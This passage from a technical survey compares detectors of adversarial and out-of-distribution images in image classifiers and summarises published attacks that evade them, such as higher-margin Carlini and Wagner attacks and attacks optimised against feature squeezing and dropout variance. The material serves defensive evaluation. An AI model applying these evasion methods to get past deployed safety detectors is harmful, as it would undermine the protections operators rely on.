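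Other attacks reach a chosen confidence directly. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) raised the logits of two wrong classes together, so that the two shared nearly all the probability and each limited the other's share. The classifier's confidence stayed at about 0.6 throughout the attack, even as the images became better at fooling a second network.

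Two thresholds would still stop an attacker who cannot reach high confidence within the budget, since the confidence at the end of the line may then be below the accepted range. Hiding the probabilities protects less well, because the attacker can tune the confidence on a substitute network.

### Changing the confidence and leaving the label alone

An attacker may not need to change the label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presented an attack that makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. For each image, the attack computes how the confidence depends on every pixel, then changes the image by one step of size ε to lower the confidence if the prediction is correct or raise it if not. If the step changes the label, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 tries. If every try changes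 the label, it leaves the image as it was.

They measured the damage to an operator who accepts only the most confident predictions. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the accepted predictions, averaged over every fraction of predictions the operator might accept. For a ResNet-50 classifier with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the AURC was 0.070 before the attack, compared with about 0.24 for accepting predictions at random. A white-box attack with ε = 0.005, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the AURC to 0.555 without changing the accuracy. The worst possible ordering, with every wrong prediction ranked above every correct one, would give about 0.58. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, almost all of the most confident fifth of predictions were wrong after the same attack.

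After the halvings, the average step on ResNet-50 was about 0.0022, or roughly half a brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small, so the white-box figures may overstate what an attacker could do with such files. The black-box version used ten other networks to compute the step and used only the target network's labels. With ε = 0.05, its average step was more than five levels for each of the five networks tested, so this objection applies less to it. It made the AURC 3.5 to 6.5 times worse.

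With a detector based on MSP, this lets through ordinary mistakes that would have raised an alarm and causes false alarms on correct predictions. An operator who watches for a drop in accuracy sees nothing wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could harm the lender by raising the model's confidence in applicants who will default.

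The attack requires knowing which predictions are correct, although an attacker could estimate this with another accurate model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) removes this requirement with an attack that raises or lowers the classifier's uncertainty whether or not the prediction is right. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) drew a random target confidence for each input and moved the classifier's confidence towards it without changing the predicted label. The resulting scores look reasonable but mean very little. An attacker could instead draw the targets from the confidence levels of natural inputs, which would also defeat a defender who compares whole batches of scores with the usual distribution.

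Raising confidence is sometimes easier than lowering it. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested both kinds of attack on graph classifiers, where the attacker adds or removes connections instead of adjusting pixels. The attacks easily raised confidence to nearly 1. Attempts to lower it often failed, especially when it was already near 0.55, because changing a single connection could put the runner-up class ahead and so change the label. An attacker can adjust pixels much more finely, and so has closer control over an image classifier's confidence.

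## What the logits show that the softmax output hides

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so an image with an ordinary softmax output can still have unusual logits. Several detectors therefore use the logits directly. Researchers first built such detectors for OOD images and later trained others to detect attacks.

### Maximum logit and energy

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows what the softmax removes. If z_max is the largest logit,

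$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = \log\frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = z_{\max} - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The last term is the log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum. It always exceeds the largest logit, by at most ln K, and the gap reaches ln K when all K classes tie. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms equally, so the constant cancels.

Either term can serve as a detection score by itself. The maximum logit score is z_max alone, and a detector flags inputs for which it is low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the log-sum-exp. They call its negative the energy of the input, a term from physics, and flag inputs with high energy. The scores treat these three sets of logits differently:

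| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp (negative energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.731 | 10 | 10.31 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 10 | 10.24 |
| 4, 3, −5 | 0.731 | 4 | 4.31 |

The logits in the third row are each 6 lower than those in the first. MSP is the same for both rows, but the other two scores fall by 6. The maximum logit cannot separate the first two rows because it depends only on the top class.

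Energy does take the other classes into account, but raising a competing class's logit increases the log-sum-exp, so the input looks more normal even though the classifier has become less sure. Three classes tied at a logit of 10 give a log-sum-exp of 11.10, higher than any row of the table. This helps explain why energy is weaker than MSP at catching ordinary mistakes. For confident predictions, energy and maximum logit are almost the same score, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by −log MSP, which is only 0.01 when the MSP is 0.99.

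Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy with a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. Their classifier gave them MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The largest logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so the maximum logit would have separated this pair just as well.

Energy doesn't necessarily reflect how common an input is in the training data, although they also argue that it does, because training lowers the energy of training examples. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. Familiar inputs still often have lower energy because they produce stronger features.

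On a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score detected an average of 67% of OOD images across six image sets at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 49% for MSP. The average AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell slightly on the house-number images. On CIFAR-100, the detection rate rose from 20% to 26% and the AUROC from 75.5% to 79.6%.

### GEN: an entropy with a longer reach

Another way to improve on MSP is to keep the probabilities and use more of them. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalised entropy. It sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, keeps the top M and computes

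$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(m)})^{\gamma}$$

A high value suggests an abnormal input. For classifiers with 1,000 classes, they recommend γ = 0.1 and M = 100.

GEN's small exponent magnifies tiny probabilities. Suppose a ten-class classifier has an MSP of 0.99. If one other class has the remaining 0.01, the ordinary entropy is 0.056 and GEN is 1.26. If the other nine classes share it equally, the entropy rises by about 40%, to 0.078, while GEN roughly quadruples, to 5.19. GEN therefore depends strongly on how many classes share the remaining probability. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of tiny and largely random probabilities could dominate the sum, so GEN uses only the M largest.

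### Temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The predicted class stays the same, but MSP can rank inputs in a different order. At T = 1, the logits (10, 9, 1) give an MSP of 0.731 and (10, 8, 8) give 0.787, so the first input looks more suspicious. At T = 2, the values are 0.618 and 0.576, so the second does.

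At T = 1, the runner-up class affects MSP most, and the first input's runner-up logit is only 1 below its largest. A higher temperature increases the influence of more distant classes, and the second input has two logits fairly close to its largest. This example shows that transformations that preserve the order of the logits can change the AUROC of MSP, contrary to what Liu, Lochman and Zach state. Their statement is true of the maximum logit.

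At very high temperatures, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 5 for the first input and 2 for the second. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as transforming the softmax score back to the logit space. However, this recovers only the gaps between logits, not the overall level that energy and maximum logit use. Temperature scaling is closer to GEN, because raising every probability to the power 0.1 and rescaling to sum to one gives exactly the softmax at T = 10.

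### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined a high temperature with a small change to the input. Their detector, ODIN, works as follows:

1. Run the image x through the classifier, divide the logits by T (often 1,000) and compute the top softmax probability, S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to every pixel.
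3. Move each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S.
4. Run the changed image through the classifier and compute the top probability again, at the same temperature.
5. Flag the image if this second probability is below the threshold.

The third step reverses the FGSM attack by using the gradient to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen, instead of less confident in the true label. ODIN uses the changed image only to compute the score, and the classifier still labels the original.

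To explain the effect of temperature, Liang and colleagues approximate the score S for large T. This approximation increases with U₁ − U₂/(2T), where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. Natural images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. But among images with the same U₁, natural ones also tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers their score. Their gaps vary more; in a picture of a dog, for example, the cat logit is close behind the dog logit and the truck logit is far below. Raising T shrinks the second term, although the benefit levels off at around T = 100.

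The change to the input helps because natural images respond to it more. To a first approximation,

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

where x̃ is the changed image and the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Even when a natural and an OOD image start with the same score, the natural one usually has the larger gradient, so its score rises more. If ε is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

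In the original tests, ODIN improved greatly on MSP for most kinds of OOD image. The table gives the share caught at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Classifier and training data | OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | cropped ImageNet photographs | 65.3% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | cropped ImageNet photographs | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | shrunken ImageNet photographs | 17.8% | 55.7% |
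| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 4.6% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 15.9% | 18.9% |

The last row is the hardest test because the unfamiliar images come from the same collection as the training images. ODIN adds only three points there.

Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images, although an operator would not normally know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. But *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) criticises this kind of tuning as too optimistic. It also excludes the shrunken photographs used in the ODIN study, because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect. It instead tunes detectors on images whose classes do not appear in the final OOD test sets. On a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN then did worse than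 MSP, with an AUROC of 82.9% against 88.0% for near OOD images and 88.0% against 90.7% for far ones.

ODIN's temperature scaling has had a more lasting influence than its change to the input. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies concluded that ODIN works mainly because a high temperature undoes the softmax, and this led researchers to the maximum logit score.

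### Training a detector on the logits

A defender can also train a second network to recognize suspicious logits. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, first compared the logits of natural and adversarial digits. The largest logit averaged 16.5 for natural digits and 8.8 for images attacked with FGSM. It averaged 10.8 for the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and 3.4 for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that it is easier for an attack to lower the other classes' logits than to raise the target's.

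They then plotted each image's smallest logit against its largest, and did the same with the softmax probabilities. The logits separated natural digits from the other images fairly well, but the probabilities did not. However, they judged this by eye, and such a plot exaggerates how much information softmax removes. On an ordinary scale, probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0000001 both look like zero, even though their natural logarithms differ by about 7. A detector using the logarithms of the probabilities would still have all the differences between the logits and would lack only their overall level.

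Their detector, Introspection-Net, has three layers of 128 neurons. It reads the logits and predicts whether the classifier's label is correct. They trained it on 5,000 natural images and 700 of each abnormal kind, including noise, unfamiliar photographs and all three attacks. These are AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Abnormal inputs | MSP | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 14.4% | 97.9% |
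| FGSM | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| DeepFool | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| misclassified images with a black patch | 67.6% | 69.8% |
| uniform noise | 85.6% | 99.9% |

The BIM result is impressive because MSP ranks those images as more normal than natural ones. But Introspection-Net takes logits as input and was also trained on examples of every attack in the test, while MSP uses no attack examples. Training the same network on softmax outputs would have separated the two effects, but the study does not report that test. It also does not include an attack aimed at the detector.

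Wen (2024) tested *HOLMES*, a detector made of several small networks that take logits as input and vote, against both unfamiliar and adaptive attacks. Some of the networks specialise in images that the classifier has given a particular label, and others use only the largest few logits. Wen trained them on FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack. By majority vote, they detected at least 99% of adversarial images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including those from attacks absent from training, and about 98% on ImageNet.

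But false alarms were common. The majority vote flagged 1.6% of natural images on MNIST, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 7.4% on ImageNet. If one CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

Wen's first adaptive test added a penalty for detection to the Carlini and Wagner attack. When aimed at one of the three detectors used on MNIST, it fooled both that detector and the classifier in 20% of attempts, and the average change to the image rose from 1.23 to 11.06. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded in 58% of attempts. The majority vote still caught 98% of the successful attacks on MNIST and 88% of those on CIFAR-10. Attacks on more than one detector at once did not converge, and Wen concluded that HOLMES was robust to attacks of this kind.

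A second test casts doubt on that conclusion. Wen ran the ordinary attack and changed only κ, the logit margin at which it stops. With κ = 12 on MNIST, the majority vote caught only 43% of the images. Their average change was about 2.56, less than a quarter of what the first attack needed to fool a single detector. The first attack evidently optimised poorly. It fooled the MNIST classifier in only 31% of attempts, though the ordinary version always succeeds. Its objective also lacked the floor that stops the ordinary attack from widening the margin further, so it could keep optimising for an aim it had already met.

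Detectors trained at κ = 6 caught only 87% of the κ = 12 images on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. Wen then retrained the detectors on images made with κ = 12, which raised detection at that setting above 99%, with slightly more false alarms. Wen did not test the retrained detectors on higher values of κ, which an attacker would probably try next.

### Why attacks can push logits down or up

These two detectors rely on adversarial images having low logits. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) found high logits in images that an attack keeps optimising after the classifier is already certain. In their earlier paper, the highest logit from a ResNet-50 classifier for any natural image in ImageNet's validation set was about 52. They changed a picture of an arctic fox until the same ResNet-50 classified it as a radio with a logit of about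 100, then 500, then 4,000, and the softmax confidence was 1 each time.

Their 2019 detector sets an upper limit on the winning logit for each class:

$$\text{threshold} = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

A quarter of the correctly classified training images have a winning logit below Q₁, and three quarters have one below Q₃. If Q₁ is 15, Q₃ is 20 and k is 3, the detector flags any image with a winning logit above 35. At k = 3, it flagged at most 0.07% of natural images in each of the five dataset-classifier combinations tested.

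Ozbulak and colleagues report that the method covers between 26% and 89% of the adversarial space, depending on the dataset and classifier. These percentages measure how much of the range from zero to the highest logit any attack reached lies above the threshold, not how many adversarial images the method detects. If the threshold is 50 and one attack reaches 500, the coverage is 90%, even if every other adversarial image has a logit of 20 and goes undetected.

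The studies disagree because they used attacks with different objectives. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 0 stop near the decision boundary. Wen followed a handwritten 3 as the attack turned it into a 9. The logit for 3 fell from 53.3 while the logit for 9 rose from 15.4, so the two met in between and the winning logit ended up lower than before. The attack that produced the radio images instead follows the gradient of the target's logit itself. Its only limit on the total change is that pixel values must stay valid, so the logit can keep growing.

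PGD and BIM usually optimise the training loss, which depends only on gaps. For a targeted attack with target t, the derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero. An attack can therefore reduce the loss by raising the target's logit or by lowering its rivals', and which of these happens depends on the network and the perturbation budget. BIM lowered the largest logit on Aigrain and Detyniecki's digits. But in Kalita and Singh's CIFAR-10 tests, PGD images had more normal energy scores than natural images, so their log-sum-exp was usually higher.

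A single upper or lower limit on the largest logit will therefore miss attacks that push it the other way. Using both limits can fail in the same way as two confidence thresholds, because an image partway between a natural one and an over-optimised one may have the wrong label and a normal largest logit. Ozbulak and colleagues accept that a white-box attacker can add a limit on the logit to the attack, and they propose their threshold only as a first check that takes little computation. Detectors that use all the logits together give an attacker more values to match, but attackers have evaded those as well.

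### How the output scores rank

Whether the overall level of the logits helps to identify OOD images depends heavily on the classifier. Liu, Lochman and Zach compared scores on six ImageNet classifiers, using four sets of OOD images. These are the average AUROCs for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
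| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.3% |

Energy is almost six points better than MSP on ViT-B/16 and almost seven points worse on ResNet-50-D. GEN, which cannot use the overall level of the logits, is the best of the four scores on five of the six classifiers. Much of the information that MSP misses is therefore still present in the smaller probabilities.

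On BiT, however, GEN caught only 19% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than MSP. Liu, Lochman and Zach acknowledge that evaluating methods directly on the test datasets, as is usual in this field, does not suit real applications. On two further datasets, GEN still led, but by a smaller margin.

### What hidden layers add

The logits are themselves a summary of the features in the previous layer. BiT reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit or any score computed from the logits.

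In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a detector that reads the features, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The score for a feature vector **z** is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

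$$\min_c\,(\mathbf{z}-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{z}-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which natural features vary widely. In the tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues, this detector had an AUROC of 84.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.6% for energy.

ViM, a later detector, more directly targets what the logits miss. It takes the part of the feature vector outside the directions in which training features mostly vary, and treats the length of that part as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. With BiT and a 5% false alarm rate, ViM detected 95% of texture images, while GEN detected 22%.

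Among the classifiers that Liu, Lochman and Zach tested, ViM's average AUROC was 6 to 11 points above GEN's on the three with at least 2,048 features, but the difference was under 3 points on the three with 1,024 or fewer. This is consistent with the final layer discarding less when it has fewer features to compress. However, the three with fewer features are all transformers, so the architecture may also be responsible.

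The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how unevenly hidden-layer scores perform. It includes two more of them: the nearest-neighbour detector and ReAct, which caps unusually strong features before the classifier computes its logits. The AUROCs are for near and far OOD images:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 88.1% / 91.0% | 77.1% / 87.6% |
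| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% / 91.1% | 76.5% / 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% / 89.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 72.1% / 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% / 90.4% | 77.4% / 93.7% |

On ImageNet, using the logits instead of MSP improves detection by about four points for far OOD images and almost nothing for near ones. Hidden-layer scores can add several more points for far images, but three of the four do worse than MSP on near ones. On near images, the Mahalanobis detector is barely better than guessing, and a version that combines several layers scores 49.7%, so adding layers does not always add useful information.

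Feature-based scores also require access to the network's internals, and most need its training data. A customer of a commercial image classifier may receive only the probabilities, which are enough to compute MSP or GEN but not ViM or even energy.

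## Comparing outputs before and after a small change

The detectors described so far score a single output for each input. Others run the classifier several times, changing the image or the network slightly each time, and measure how much the softmax output changes. A classifier should still recognise a natural picture of a dog after slight blurring. An attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which blurring may destroy. If the pattern is destroyed, the output moves back towards the true class, so the outputs before and after blurring differ even if the classifier was confident at first.

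### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the observation that images contain more detail than a classifier needs. A handwritten digit stays readable when every pixel is pure black or white, but the 256 grey levels of the original give an attacker room for small adjustments. Their detector removes such detail and compares the results:

1. Run the image through the classifier and record the softmax probabilities.
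2. Make simplified copies of the image. One copy has fewer colour levels: to keep i bits, multiply each pixel value (from 0 to 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window. For colour images, a third averages similar patches from a wider area.
3. Run each copy through the same classifier.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the copy's probabilities and the original's, class by class. This sum is the ℓ1 distance.
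5. Flag the image if the largest of these distances exceeds the threshold.

The distance runs from 0 to 2. For example, the outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) are 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4 apart. If the classifier is certain of one class before the change and of another afterwards, the distance is 2.

The rounded and filtered copies help detect different attacks. Rounding erases small changes to many pixels. For example, with one bit, a pixel that an attacker has raised from 0.10 to 0.40 still rounds to 0. The median filter removes large changes to isolated pixels, which rounding does not erase.

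Xu and colleagues set the threshold using natural images alone, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. They then tested up to eleven non-adaptive attacks on each dataset:

| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of copies that did best against these attacks. The averages also don't show how much detection varied between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack, but only 21% of successful FGSM images and 55% of successful BIM images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger changes these older attacks make are harder to remove. At a false alarm rate of 1.3%, the overall detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to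 62%.

The thresholds depend on how much the copies disturb natural images. Digits barely change, but median smoothing alone lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on natural images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so the CIFAR-10 threshold has to be high. The ℓ1 distance is twice the probability that moves between classes, so at that threshold more than half of the probability can move without raising an alarm.

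### Two ways past the detector

An attacker can get past feature squeezing by aiming for a more confident mistake. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with larger values of κ, the logit margin at which it stops. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. Nothing in the attack's objective referred to the detector. These are the results of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where success means fooling the classifier and escaping detection:

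| κ | Success | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

On MNIST, raising κ from 10 to 40 increased the success rate from 0% to 87% and the ℓ2 change from 1.96 to 3.59. BIM succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 when it could change each pixel value by 0.07, or about 18 levels out of 255, but on MNIST it needed plainly visible changes.

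In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed an attack against the detector itself. The attack optimises the image and its smoothed copy together, so that each step moves both towards a wrong label. It leaves the colour-reduced copy out of the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, which makes the gradient zero. Instead, it repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps only images whose full score, including the colour-reduced copy, is below 0.3076, the threshold in an early version of the detector.

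The attack succeeded on every image tested. The average ℓ2 change was 4.76 on MNIST, compared with 1.38 for an undefended classifier, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.21. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, while the natural images they came from averaged 0.225, so the detector rated the attacked images as slightly more normal.

Smoothing alone gave no protection on CIFAR-10, where the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 0.205 with the median filter and 0.214 without it. Carlini and Wagner found a similar result for a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 window. The filter corrected 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples from an attack designed without the filter in mind. But it is equivalent to an extra network layer, and when they attacked the filter and classifier as a single network, the average change needed did not increase.

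He and colleagues also tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's suggestion of making an attacker evade several detectors at once. When they combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 change needed rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images that evaded one detector often evaded another, which made it easier to evade all three.

Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack on their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold is about 100 times stricter. The attack succeeded in 68% of untargeted attempts and in 24% of attempts to make the classifier choose the least likely digit. Many of the images were unrecognisable. With the change to each pixel limited to 0.3, at most 1% of attempts succeeded.

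That last figure probably makes the detector look better than it is. Xu and colleagues describe clipping the attack's changes to the limit, and an attack that searched within the limit from the start might do better. MNIST also suits the defence unusually well, because most pixels are nearly black or white and must change by almost 0.5 before one-bit rounding gives a different result. With the five bits used for CIFAR-10, a change of just over 8 levels out of 255 always alters the rounded value, and smaller changes often do. Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on colour images because they lacked a version of the patch-averaging filter that the attack could use.

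They also tried making the detector unpredictable by drawing the cutoff between black and white at random. This reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. An attack that accounted for three possible cutoffs raised the rate back to about 47%, with even larger changes to the images.

### Changing the network: variance under dropout

A defender can also put the randomness inside the network. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, use dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Normally all the units are active once training is over. Feinman and colleagues keep dropout on, run the same image through the network T = 50 times and compute the variance of the softmax outputs p₁ to p_T:

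$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right\|^2$$

If every run gives the same output, U is 0. If half the runs assign probability 1 to one class and the other half assign probability 1 to another, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. A high U suggests an abnormal input.

Attacks that stop near a decision boundary tend to raise the variance. On CIFAR-10, U was higher for the attacked image than for the original in 93% of cases with a Carlini and Wagner attack, and 83% with a version of BIM that stopped as soon as the label changed. When BIM continued well past that point, the share fell to 4%. Confident mistakes are therefore very stable under dropout, and a detector based on variance alone would rate most of these images as more normal than the originals.

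Feinman and colleagues added an estimate of how common an image's hidden features are in the training data to fill this gap. They trained the combined detector on the same kinds of attack, and it had an overall AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner tested the variance detector by itself. It caught 75% of the images from their non-adaptive attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack targeted a single function that combined the classifier and the detector, with an extra class for detected images. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They concluded that the attack failed because no single weight could balance U against the other terms in the objective, since U depends on probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude.

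In their second attempt, they fixed several random dropout patterns, each of which gives a slightly different network, and searched for an image that all of these networks assign to the target class. This search did not use U. An image that fools enough of these networks will probably also fool a network with a new random pattern, and its variance will then be low. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

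Evading this defence did require larger changes to the images. The average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences they studied that was "not completely broken". They explain that fooling a randomised network is about as hard as fooling a separately trained network that the attacker can't see. The extra effort also benefits the attacker, since 90% of the MNIST images fooled another network trained on different data.

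In *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) refine the method by choosing, for each image, the probabilities of units staying active that minimize the output variance. They expect this to lower the variance more for natural images than for attacked ones, which would reduce false alarms at a given threshold.

### When the extra runs add information

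Running the classifier again is worthwhile only if the new outputs contain something that the first did not. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. Their consistency score combines two measurements:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

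S is the share of the six changes that leave the predicted label the same, and D is the average absolute change in MSP. If five of the six changes leave the label the same and D is 0.1, C is 0.87.

They first used the score to find ordinary mistakes on natural images. Across 201 evaluations, its average AUROC was below that of MSP in every family of classifiers:

| Classifiers | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency |
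|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

A frozen network keeps the weights it learned from ImageNet, and only its new final layer is trained on the task. For the frozen convolutional networks, the logit margin scored 0.874, energy 0.784 and label stability alone 0.700. Energy did badly partly because the new final layers left the logits poorly scaled. Using the consistency score was also 8 to 15 times slower than a single run.

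The explanation starts from a theorem about label flips. Suppose an operation such as blurring flips an image's label from class a to class b. Let γ be the logit margin of the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes the operation makes to the logits.

1. Before the operation, class a's logit is at least γ above class b's, because b is at best the runner-up.
2. Afterwards, b's logit is at least as high as a's. The operation has therefore closed the whole gap, so Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ γ.
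3. This difference is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|. For any two numbers, that sum is at most √2 times the square root of Δ_a² + Δ_b².
4. The square root is at most ‖Δ‖, the length of the full list of changes. Therefore

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

For instance, if the margin is 3, the smallest change to the logits that can flip the label lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5. The length of this change is 1.5√2, or about 2.12. Multiplying it by √2 gives 3, which is exactly the margin, so no constant smaller than √2 would work.

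A flip thus depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on the displacement ‖Δ‖, the distance the logits move. The extra runs can help only if the logits tend to move differently for right and wrong predictions that have the same original logits. Kalita and Singh grouped natural images by margin and tested whether displacement identified the errors within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Most of the images that flipped had small margins, so a detector could have found them from the original output.

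An operator can use the same inequality to certify new images with only one run per image. The operator first measures √2‖Δ‖ on a set of unlabelled natural images, takes each image's largest value across the six changes, and finds the level that only 5% of these values exceed. If a new image's margin is above that level, the operator certifies that none of the six changes will flip its label. The chance that an image is certified and its label still flips is at most 5%, and the observed rate never exceeded 0.3%. The certificate covered 23% of images, and the classifier labelled 98.9% of those correctly. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the measured ones, so it doesn't extend to attacks.

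The extra runs do add information when the classifier's confidence is inflated. Random noise often makes CIFAR-10 classifiers confidently wrong, and blurring removes some of the noise. On noisy images, a score based only on the blurred copy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. The benefit did not transfer well to unfamiliar conditions. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on every kind of image corruption except noise and then tested it on noise, the consistency measurements improved its AUROC by only 0.002.

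### Consistency under attack

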